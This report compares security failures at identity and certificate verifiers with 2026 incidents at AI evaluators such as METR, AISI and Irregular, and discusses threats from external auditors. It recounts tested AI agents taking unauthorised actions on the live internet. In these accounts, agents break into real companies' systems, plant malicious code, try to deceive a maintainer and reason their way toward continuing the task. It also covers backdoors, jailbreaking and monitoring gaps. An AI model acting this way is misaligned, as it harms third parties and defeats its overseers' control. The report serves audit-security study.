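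In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, published a list of about 270 suspicious certificates from several authorities. Symantec traced 127 of them to CrossCert, a South Korean partner that could issue certificates in Symantec's name. In *Issue T*, its account of the affair, Symantec said its software had flagged the certificates correctly. CrossCert's managers had told staff to override the flags so they could run tests, and Symantec did not review the overrides.

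Google investigated further, and its Chrome team said in March 2017 that the 127 certificates had grown to "at least 30,000", in a statement reproduced in Fordham University's *Google slaps Symantec for sloppy certs, slow show of SNAFUs* (2017). The larger figure should be treated with caution because it roughly matches the total number of certificates that CrossCert and three other partners had issued, which Symantec promised to recheck. Mozilla lists 127 confirmed cases at CrossCert, and Symantec said it had no evidence of problems with the other partners' certificates. But Symantec based that view partly on the partners' own records and audits, which were unreliable.

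Symantec relied mainly on outside audits to supervise its partners. These went wrong in several ways:

- **CrossCert:** To save money, CrossCert had Ernst & Young's Korean firm examine only part of its certificate business. The auditors did not mention this limit in their report. All 127 certificates also dated from well before or just after the year that the latest audit covered.
- **Certsuperior:** Until 2016, this partner's audits came from an unlicensed auditor. A later audit found poorly trained staff and an insecure network. Symantec had the problems fixed but did not check the certificates already issued.
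- **Certisur:** The company apparently never had an audit against the Baseline Requirements.

Symantec admitted in *Questions for Symantec*, an email exchange, that it and its auditor, KPMG, had both failed to notice that some required audits were missing.

Symantec's audit reports for 2015 did disclose that unauthorised employees could issue certificates and that nobody had properly reviewed the system's logs. Mozilla acknowledges that it received these reports and raised no objection. So some of Symantec's failures continued because auditors missed them, and others because the people who read the audits did not act.

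Symantec objected strongly to the browser makers' plans, according to TuneTheWeb's *Thoughts on Google versus Symantec*, but it could not keep their trust. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a gradual withdrawal of trust that ended in October 2018, and Mozilla followed a similar timetable. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. Browser makers had stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, but they gave website owners more than a year to replace Symantec's certificates because so many sites used them.

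### Certificate Transparency

Ayer found the CrossCert certificates by searching Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records, run by several organisations, of the certificates that authorities issue. An authority submits each new certificate to one or more logs and gets back a signed receipt, in which the log's operator promises to publish the certificate within a set time. Browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without valid receipts, so authorities have to disclose their certificates for them to work in those browsers.

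Operators can add entries to a log but are not supposed to change or delete them. Each log regularly publishes a short code calculated from all its entries. If the operator altered an old entry, the code would no longer match the earlier ones, and outsiders who had kept copies could detect the change. Website owners can search the logs for certificates in their name that they never requested, or pay a service to do so.

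In the DigiNotar attack, the intruder created the false Google certificate on 10 July 2011, the interception began on 4 August and the public learned of it on 28 August. If browsers had required certificates to be publicly logged at the time, the intruder would have had to either publish the certificate, giving Google more than three weeks' warning before the interception, or use one that browsers would reject.

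The CrossCert case is a real example. After Symantec's earlier scandal over test certificates, Chrome had begun requiring the company to log its new certificates publicly. Of the 127 certificates Ayer found, 31 were still valid, and CrossCert had issued the newest of these only a day before he published his list.

Certificate Transparency exposes a false certificate only after an authority has issued it, and only if someone examines the logs. Ayer could easily find the CrossCert certificates by searching for the words "test" and "example". The log entry for an ordinary-looking certificate does not show whether the authority skipped its checks, although the owner of the domain name may know that they never asked for the certificate.

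### Different failures, different defences

| Case | What went wrong | How it came to light | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | Support agents sold access | Some agents caught internally; attackers revealed the wider scheme | Estimated cost of $180–400 million |
| ChoicePoint | Thieves posed as businesses | Company discovered it, years after the first subpoenas | $15 million settlement |
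| Court Ventures | A criminal posed as an investigator | US Secret Service told Experian | 13-year sentence for Ngo |
| DigiNotar | An intruder issued false certificates | Staff found some; a Gmail user reported the one in use | Bankruptcy |
| Symantec | Staff and a partner issued improper certificates | A researcher searched public logs | Loss of browser trust and sale of the business |

Stricter hiring only partly protects against staff selling access, because someone who was honest when hired may later accept a bribe. Limiting how many records each person can open and looking for patterns across everyone who opens them helps more. When criminals pose as genuine customers to get access, the company can check their story before approving them, but it also needs to keep checking what they do with the data.

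False certification harms people who never dealt with the verifier, such as the Gmail users in Iran. Publishing every certificate helps protect them, and this is possible because a website's certificate contains nothing secret. A company cannot publish the passport photos its staff have opened, so detecting a bribed employee or a sham customer depends much more on the company's own monitoring.

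## Security incidents at AI evaluators

In 2026, AI auditors and other contractors to AI developers had a series of security incidents. In some, outsiders attacked the contractor to gain access to models or data. In others, a model that an auditor was testing attacked third parties on the internet.

### Attacks on METR

METR holds confidential material from several AI developers. METR (2026) sorts its data into four grades of sensitivity. The lowest covers material it has already published, and the second covers unpublished work on public models. The third covers results from private models, hidden chains of thought, and login keys for unreleased models or models without safeguards. The highest covers trade secrets such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents. METR keeps the upper two grades behind internal barriers, so staff who work only with public models do not have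 access to them.

In March 2026 one such researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The server was behind a Google login, but the app was "vibe-coded" (mostly written by an AI), and a flaw silently switched off the login check. The server stayed open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and took an API key, the password that a program uses to call a model, for METR's public-model account. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of free credits that METR had received from the developer.

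METR suspects that the attacker found the server by looking through newly registered websites, perhaps in Certificate Transparency logs. These public logs, which exposed CrossCert's false certificates, may also help attackers find new sites that are badly defended.

Nobody noticed the $600,000 of extra use because METR often runs very large batches of tests, and its staff were used to seeing strange error messages when they tested unreleased models. Its dashboard did not show everyone the requests that had hit usage limits, and because the credits were free, there was no bill to alert anyone. METR also had no way to put a spending limit on the key.

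After tracing the problem, METR cut off the researcher's access, replaced the credentials on the server, wiped the researcher's laptop and told the AI company concerned. Its security consultant, Calif, checked the findings. METR then tightened its rules about keeping its keys on personal machines, began reviewing apps before staff make them public, and added spending alerts where it could.

In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have sought access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up their logins.

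Around the same time, METR's public website for reading test transcripts had a query tool with a bug that could give visitors unpublished data. The database behind the tool was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive outputs. The attackers tried the tool in passing, and METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. An independent security researcher reported the bug to METR, which took the tool offline and paid a reward.

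METR had already taken the tool down once, when it shut off nearly all its public services after the warning, but it restored the tool a few days later without noticing the bug.

METR believes that the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either incident. This claim is easy to accept for the March incident, because the researcher had no sensitive access. For the May incident, it depends more on METR's logs. METR argues that a thief would have had to find the bug, identify the right transcripts and download them without triggering any error messages, which seems unlikely. However, METR has since expanded its logging of database queries, so its records from May were presumably less complete. Before publication, METR showed its account to several of the AI companies it works with and made what it calls minor wording changes after their feedback.

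METR calls both incidents near-misses. It has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a security lead, made its credentials expire sooner and closed systems it no longer needed. Like AU10TIX and Sumsub, it had a SOC 2 certificate. METR's was a Type I, which covers the design of an organisation's controls on a particular date but not how well they work over time.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

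In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its model Mythos Preview only to a limited number of companies, because it was unusually good at finding security flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's source backed up the story with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

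One member of the group worked for a contractor and had permission to use Anthropic's models and software for evaluation work, according to a longer extract from the story published on Slashdot. The group combined this access with a guess about the new model's online location that drew on details leaked from another contractor, Mercor.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It did not name the vendor, and said it had no indication that the activity had spread further. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group reportedly still had access and had not used the model for cyberattacks.

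Much of this comes from one anonymous source. "Evaluation work" could also mean anything from independent auditing to routine rating of a model's answers, so the contractor may not have been an auditor in the usual sense. The incident is still the clearest public example of someone using evaluation access to reach a model they were not supposed to have. The reports describe people using the model remotely and do not suggest that anyone copied its weights. That would have been much worse, because Anthropic could not have cut off a stolen copy.

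Auditors were also only a small part of the attack surface. About 40 companies had access to Mythos Preview, and David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of employees of those companies could probably use it. He thought a leak was almost bound to happen.

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It is not an auditor either. The company confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by an attack on LiteLLM, a free tool that connects apps to AI services (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A hacking group had planted code in LiteLLM to steal credentials. The code was removed within hours, but it could still spread widely because LiteLLM is typically downloaded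 millions of times a day.

The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. Mercor confirmed the breach but did not answer Nolan's questions about the gang's claims. Meta paused its work with the company, according to a WIRED story cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026).

If Bloomberg's source is right, a leak at one contractor helped people get into a model through another contractor. Anthropic could have checked the second contractor's security thoroughly and still missed this risk.

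### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

In July 2026, AI agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to break in and find a hidden piece of data. It tested seven models in 122 runs, and the unauthorised actions occurred in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run.

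In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. It had also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking. No agent broke out of its isolated machine into AISI's other systems.

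According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the simulated networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but contained no instructions on how agents could use the open internet. AISI says it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions.

In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the permitted scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But agents also took unauthorised actions in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation.

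The unauthorised activity started on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. By then the agents had been active for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests while they were running.

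Later that day AISI disabled access to the tested models for all users and briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI also worked with GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, to remove what the agent had left behind. OpenAI says AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, the day before the public report.

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents. Later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol also used a credential that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unauthorised actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, but the comparison is weak because the runs could affect each other.

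AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access. It is adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. It is also searching its past tests for similar behaviour and plans an independent review by METR. The security expert Bruce Schneier called AISI's lessons "good" in an interview with Inside AI Policy (*Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

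### One testing company and four developers

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company formerly known as Pattern Labs, runs cyber tests for several leading AI developers. In one of its tests, a model helps a malicious employee extract data from a fictional company's database. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers believed no real company had the name they invented. They had missed a little-known website with a matching domain name.

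The matching name did harm only because the test environment was also connected to the internet by mistake. In a handful of runs, models left the simulation, attacked the real website and got into a live production database.

The companies' accounts do not fully explain the internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes it to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular in one place and to a misconfiguration that neither company knew about in another. Irregular says the access was unintentional, but also that realistic tests sometimes need the internet. The companies needed a clearer agreement if one of them wanted the connection without the other knowing, or a check of the equipment if neither wanted it. They have since promised to do both.

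OpenAI's disclosure of the unrelated Hugging Face break-in on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. By 24 July it had found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. All six took place in or through Irregular's environment. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

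Irregular then told OpenAI, and similar incidents came to light at Meta and Google.

| Developer | When it happened | How the developer found out | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, and from April | Its own searches, in July and August | 30 July; 9 September |
| OpenAI | Date not given | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Date not given | Not stated | By 6 August |
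| Google | May 2026 | Someone told it at the end of July | 18 September |

OpenAI's model broke into a real website that shared the fictional target's name, and Irregular found no effects beyond that site's own data. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model reportedly changed another company's internal systems (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A reporter told the public radio station WUWM (2026) that Meta refused to give further details.

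Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems. In each case it stopped after determining that the company was real, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison (2026). It reportedly retrieved no information from them (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google had decided that the incident did not require public disclosure and confirmed it only after the press had the story. Google said that the companies knew about the intrusions and that it had revised its testing procedures.

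Irregular says that every disclosure after 30 July concerns the same underlying issue, which it traces to a single test scenario, but this is probably too simple. Anthropic's three original incidents came from three different scenarios, and only one involved the matching name. In another, a model uploaded malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company unconnected with the test. Anthropic's cases all involved an open internet connection, but the matching name explains only some of the harm.

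Several clients shared one testing company, so the same mistake could affect all of them. The mistake went unnoticed for about six months, from January until Anthropic's search in July. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Records of hacking tests are full of hacking, so ordinary security software flags almost everything in them. Irregular also typically has only 48 to 72 hours to finish thousands of simulations.

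In AISI's tests, by comparison, 8% of runs included unauthorised actions. AISI used different models and tasks and had deliberately enabled internet access, so the gap does not show how much any one of these factors matters.

Anthropic's first search also missed the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of transcripts that the search had left out, while gathering transcripts for METR to review. METR's review therefore helped uncover the incident before METR had received the records. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

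Irregular disabled the affected test and reviewed its logs. It says it will recheck fictional names before each run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time. It is also expanding manual review, agreeing on each test's setup with clients in more detail, and creating a team to challenge its security assumptions.

### How much the models were to blame

At first Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. The prompts had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, so treating real systems as part of the exercise seemed reasonable.

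Six weeks later, Anthropic (2026) had largely changed its view. Its researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 could see and restarted it from various points in the transcript. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless in pursuing its task and that its reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

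Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, it went ahead significantly less often. An unreleased research model stopped on its own once it realised its target was real, which Anthropic initially found encouraging. But the model carried on in most of the reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck.

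Clearer instructions would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but may not have been enough for Mythos 5. In a simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models always correctly stated that the environment was simulated before doing anything harmful.

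Irregular thinks there is little to learn about the models, because the website lacked common security measures and most frontier models could have broken into it. That is a fair point about the models' abilities, but their willingness to attack is more worrying. Anthropic's revised account is more credible because it is less flattering to the company's own product. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff.

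Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. It paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and later resumed them under new rules, set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026):

- **Isolation:** Tests run without internet access by default, and auditors verify this before each evaluation.
- **Preparation:** Auditors check for weaknesses in the test environment and confirm that the task is solvable.
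- **Instructions:** Every prompt says what the model may and may not do. It should tell the model not to use the internet, for example, instead of claiming that there is no internet.
- **Monitoring:** A live monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes beyond its limits.

Anthropic also admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had spent months strengthening its own systems while outside companies ran its models, with reduced safeguards, on their own systems.

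### Causes that identity checkers share

Most of these incidents had more than one cause.

| Incident | Outside attack | Misconfiguration | Unclear instructions | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March | Yes | Yes, the login check failed | No | No |
| METR, May | Yes, apparently without success | Yes, the query tool and its database | No | No |
| Mythos Preview | Yes, with a contractor's access | Not reported | No | No |
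| Mercor | Yes, through a software supplier | Not reported | No | No |
| AISI | No | In some prompts; internet access was deliberate | Yes | Yes |
| Irregular | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Anthropic's later view |

An identity checker could suffer any of the outside attacks in the table, as well as the same misconfigurations. For example, METR's open server in March resembles Persona's exposed test site, because in both cases someone had set up a server outside the main systems without a basic protection.

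Unclear instructions can also cause incidents at an identity-verification company, if support staff don't know when they may open a customer's file. But these incidents usually expose records the company already holds, and a supervisor can ask the staff what they were doing. AISI's agents could act on a misunderstanding on the open internet and affect people who had nothing to do with the test.

Model behaviour is the one cause with no real equivalent at identity checkers, because passport scans cannot act on their own. If an identity checker leaves its database open, someone still has to find it and copy the data. When Irregular left its test environment open, the models found the connection themselves and used it to attack other companies. An identity checker could take on a similar risk by giving capable AI agents control of its own systems, but an auditor that tests models for hacking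 skills has to work with such agents.

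## How far the identity cases carry over to AI audits

Criminals usually attack identity-verification companies for money. A frontier AI model attracts some of the same criminals, but also governments and rival developers with far greater resources. Several published threat models for outside access to AI systems describe who might attack, what they would want and how they might get it.

### Who might attack through an auditor

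The most detailed threat model comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff of AI companies and auditors. Google supported the project. The paper lists seven risks.

| Risk | What would happen | Main suspects |
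|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | States, competitors |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model | States, competitors, criminals, insiders |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by adding a hidden backdoor | States, competitors, criminals, insiders |
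| Jailbreaking | Someone tricks the model into ignoring its safety training | States, criminals |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals an auditor's login | States, criminals |
| Access persistence | A login still works after the audit ends, and someone uses it | States, criminals, compromised auditors |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material gets out by mistake | None |

A state might want a working copy of the model and be patient enough to work towards it in stages, starting with an auditor's login and moving towards the systems that hold the weights. A competitor may care more about how the developer trained the model. It could also query the model on a huge scale and train its own model on the answers (distillation). OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through ordinary customer access. Criminals mostly want help with fraud and hacking, and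 a login to a version without safeguards would give them that.

Insiders can steal information without breaking in. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage over information about the company's AI data centres. An auditor's staff could also take information this way. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), an earlier paper led by Charnock, warns that in extreme cases auditors could misuse the models, and that even knowing how a developer's security works is a risk.

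Hurel and colleagues also rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. They rate the ability to change a model's weights or safety controls as the most dangerous overall, and ordinary queries and test results as among the least. But they rate queries as high-risk for jailbreaking, and test results as high-risk for accidental exposure, which METR's faulty query tool made possible in May 2026. They call the ratings indicative, and many of their examples do not involve auditing. The closest of these to an audit is from February 2023, when Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers and the full weights ended up on the public file-sharing network BitTorrent.

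Tlaie and Farrell describe the threats to remote evaluations, in which auditors work from outside the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers often have to expose login credentials over the internet, and that an attacker who got them from a poorly secured auditor might be able to copy the model's weights, remove safety controls or insert a backdoor.

*AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, sorts the risks by who would be harmed. Developers could lose trade secrets and their controls against misuse. Researchers could face claims that they broke a contract or infringed copyright. People whose data an auditor examines could lose their privacy. For example, auditing a lending model for discrimination might require loan applicants' personal details. The last two groups get little attention in RUSI's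 categories.

Charnock and colleagues point out that a court order can also expose secrets. A US federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and courts could similarly order an auditor to hand over its records.

The RUSI report mentions that models can misbehave by themselves, but it deliberately concentrates on human attackers and human mistakes, which left a large gap. By early August, three months after the report, it was publicly known that models in tests run by AISI and Irregular had attacked outsiders without any human telling them to.

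### Where the comparison holds

Like an identity checker, an AI auditor collects valuable material from several clients. METR staff investigated an incident inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and in October Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. One non-profit therefore knows a good deal about the inner workings of two rival companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gives auditors information it cannot publish, so they tend to receive the material that would do the most harm if it leaked.

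Long supplier chains are a problem in both industries. At Merkur, the weak point was apparently a firm that connected the client's website to Sumsub. In the Mythos Preview case, details from a leak at one contractor reportedly helped people misuse another contractor's access. Hurel and colleagues describe an August 2025 attack in which attackers stole login tokens belonging to Salesloft's Drift chatbot and used them to take large volumes of customer data from Salesforce, a separate service. An auditor that connects a similar tool to its own systems takes on the same risk.

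The comparison also holds for harm to people who never chose the verifier. Gmail users in Iran had no say in whether browsers trusted DigiNotar. If criminals stole a model through an auditor and used it to attack a hospital, the patients would probably never have heard of the auditor. They could not have chosen a different one, so an auditor faces little direct pressure from the people its mistakes could hurt most.

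### Where it weakens

AI audits involve far fewer people than the identity cases did. ChoicePoint had more than 50,000 business customers, and Discord's support staff had to open files from strangers all day. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI. Only three people worked on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). A developer can vet six people individually and notice if one of them behaves oddly. A criminal would also find it hard to pose as a new client of an auditor that has only a handful. But each member of a small team may have a lot of access, and an attacker can easily find out who they are.

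An AI auditor can also do much of its work without taking a copy of the model, whereas an identity checker has to receive a passport photo at least once, even if it deletes the photo immediately. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can run white-box tests while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This removes the easiest way to steal the weights, but the auditor still leaves with findings and knowledge. Casper and colleagues also warn that certain internal signals could let someone reconstruct the weights, and Goyal and colleagues note that people have extracted training data using even ordinary customer access.

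The biggest difference is what a thief could steal. An identity checker holds millions of records of modest value, so a thief who copies 1% of them has something to sell. Model weights are a single asset of enormous value, and a small part of them is probably not much use to a thief. A limit on how much data can leave a system could therefore protect weights better than passport photos, provided it stops the thief well before the copy is complete. If the limit fails, the thief can take all the weights. Their value also makes it worthwhile for a state to spend years trying to steal them.

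The comparison is close again after a theft, because nobody can recall a stolen face scan or a stolen model. By contrast, a company can cancel a password, and a certificate authority can revoke a certificate. Unlike a face, which lasts a lifetime, the model will fall behind newer ones, but the thief can keep using or copying it for as long as it is useful.

### One shared auditor or ten separate ones

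Several developers rely on the same few auditors, so it matters whether sharing an auditor makes the developers safer. The following figures are illustrative and do not estimate real risks.

Suppose ten developers each use a separate auditor, and each auditor has a 2% chance per year of a compromise that exposes its client's secrets. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is about 18% (1 − 0.98^10). Now suppose all ten use one auditor, also with a 2% yearly risk, and a compromise there exposes every client. The last column shows a shared auditor with better security.

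| In one year | Ten separate auditors, 2% risk each | One shared auditor, 2% risk | One shared auditor, 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that any developer is exposed | 18% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance that three or more are exposed | Under 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance that all ten are exposed | Practically zero | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected number exposed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

If each auditor has a 2% risk of a leak, sharing auditors among developers makes leaks rarer but much larger, and the expected number of exposed developers stays the same. Each developer faces a 2% risk either way, so it has no reason of its own to prefer one arrangement. The difference appears only across the whole industry. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes a similar problem among financial firms that rely on the same few AI models, where each firm's choice may be reasonable but the choices together create a weakness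 that no single firm can see or fix.

Whether a shared auditor or separate auditors are safer depends on how much harm each further leak adds. If the main fear is that criminals will get hold of one powerful model without safeguards, the first leak causes most of the harm, and a shared auditor is better because it lowers the chance of any leak. If the main fear is that an attacker will learn every leading developer's unfixed weaknesses at once, separate auditors are better. Financial researchers tend to worry about the second kind of event. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026), which simulates a banking system, finds that dependence on a few AI vendors can turn one company's incident into a system-wide crisis, and suggests studying limits on such dependence.

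A shared auditor might also have better security, because ten clients could jointly pay for a security team that a small auditor could not afford. If this cut the yearly risk from 2% to 0.5%, the expected number of exposed developers would fall by three-quarters, though there would still be a 1-in-200 chance each year that all ten were exposed at once. But an auditor that holds ten developers' secrets is a more attractive target. If stronger attackers raised its yearly risk to 4%, the expected number would instead double from 0.2 to 0.4. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) describes the same trade-off for large cloud providers, which benefit their customers but can become a single point of failure.

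Apollo Research gives another reason for developers to share auditors, which is that few people specialize in detecting deceptive models and one auditor can apply their skills at several developers. Apollo stands to benefit from this argument, but there is a real shortage of qualified auditors.

Real arrangements are more complicated than the example. Separate auditors may use the same software, so one flaw could compromise several of them at once. An auditor with several clients can store each client's material separately, so that a break-in exposes only one client. Irregular's faulty test setup affected four developers, but each developer's models did different damage. Developers also use more than one auditor. Anthropic, for example, is working with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. If three auditors held the same secrets and each had an independent 2% yearly risk of a leak,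 the developer's yearly risk would be almost 6%. Dividing an audit among several auditors reduces the damage from each leak only if each auditor sees a different part.

### The case for granting access anyway

Some researchers think leaks by auditors are unlikely and manageable enough that developers should worry more about the downsides of refusing access. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that technical, physical and legal safeguards could reduce the risk to about the level posed by a developer's own employees. They added that employees may be more dangerous, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Charnock and colleagues agree that auditors could be safer in some respects, since a contract can require them to wait before joining a competitor.

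This is a fair reply to developers who trust thousands of employees but object to six auditors. But auditors add to the risk from employees, which the Google case suggests is not trivial. Casper and colleagues also doubt whether, without support from the law, companies could hold auditors to the rules as firmly as they hold their own staff.

None of the 2026 incidents is known to have involved the theft of model weights through an auditor, which is reassuring, but the record is short. Suppose, generously, that ten auditors had each had deep access for three years. Even if each had a 2% yearly chance of losing a model, there would be a 55% chance that none had lost one. A clean record of that length would therefore not show whether the yearly risk is 2% or much smaller.

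The harm from refusing access is easier to overlook, because problems that auditors never find go unreported. During METR's three weeks at Anthropic, its tester found that changing a single setting could cause the company's systems to mislabel the activity of internal AI agents, making it much less likely that anyone would monitor them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Missed problems can be expensive for developers too. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The first recommendation on RUSI's web page for the report by Hurel and colleagues is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

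How much a refusal of access hinders an audit depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small detectors with different amounts of access, data and computing power. Extra queries helped much more than a view of the internals when the task was to measure whether a simple model treated two groups differently. But access was essential for catching a developer that secretly substituted the model's answer to a different question. Detectors that saw only the final answer did no better than guessing, however much data they had.

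A small amount of access to a large language model's internal signals helped considerably in detecting its lies. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts without internal signals averaged 0.90. Detectors given signals from just one of the model's layers, the stages in which it processes text, scored 0.92 after training on only 100 transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Even the detectors with the most access and data averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in their training data.

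These results weaken the case for refusing all internal access, but how much access an auditor needs depends on the task. For detecting lies, opening the extra layers would increase what an auditor could leak but do little to improve detection. For catching substituted answers, opening even the last remaining layer, the one closest to the model's input, improved the results substantially when there was enough data. The experiments cover only three tasks and provide little evidence about the value of seeing a company's logs or talking to its staff.

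Developers are also poorly placed to make this choice alone. A developer that refuses access protects its own secrets, while much of the harm from an undetected danger may fall on other people. Charnock and colleagues also note that companies that volunteer for scrutiny take on legal and reputational risks that others can avoid by refusing.

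## Experiments and records on how auditors' incentives shape their findings

Deep access does little good if an auditor has a reason to misreport what it found. The best evidence on how much such incentives matter comes from factories in western India, where four economists changed how auditors got their clients and fees and measured the effect on their reports.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

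*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system whose reports were considered unreliable by regulators, auditors and factories alike. A factory could reportedly buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200–300), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings. Formal safeguards required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred them from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certification for a false report.

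The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 with the regulator's help and covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly picked about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. **Random assignment:** The researchers chose each factory's auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept it.
2. **Central payment:** A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
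3. **Re-checks:** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. **Incentive pay:** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and the rest 40,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked some of the factories still under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but only 41% of the re-check readings were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

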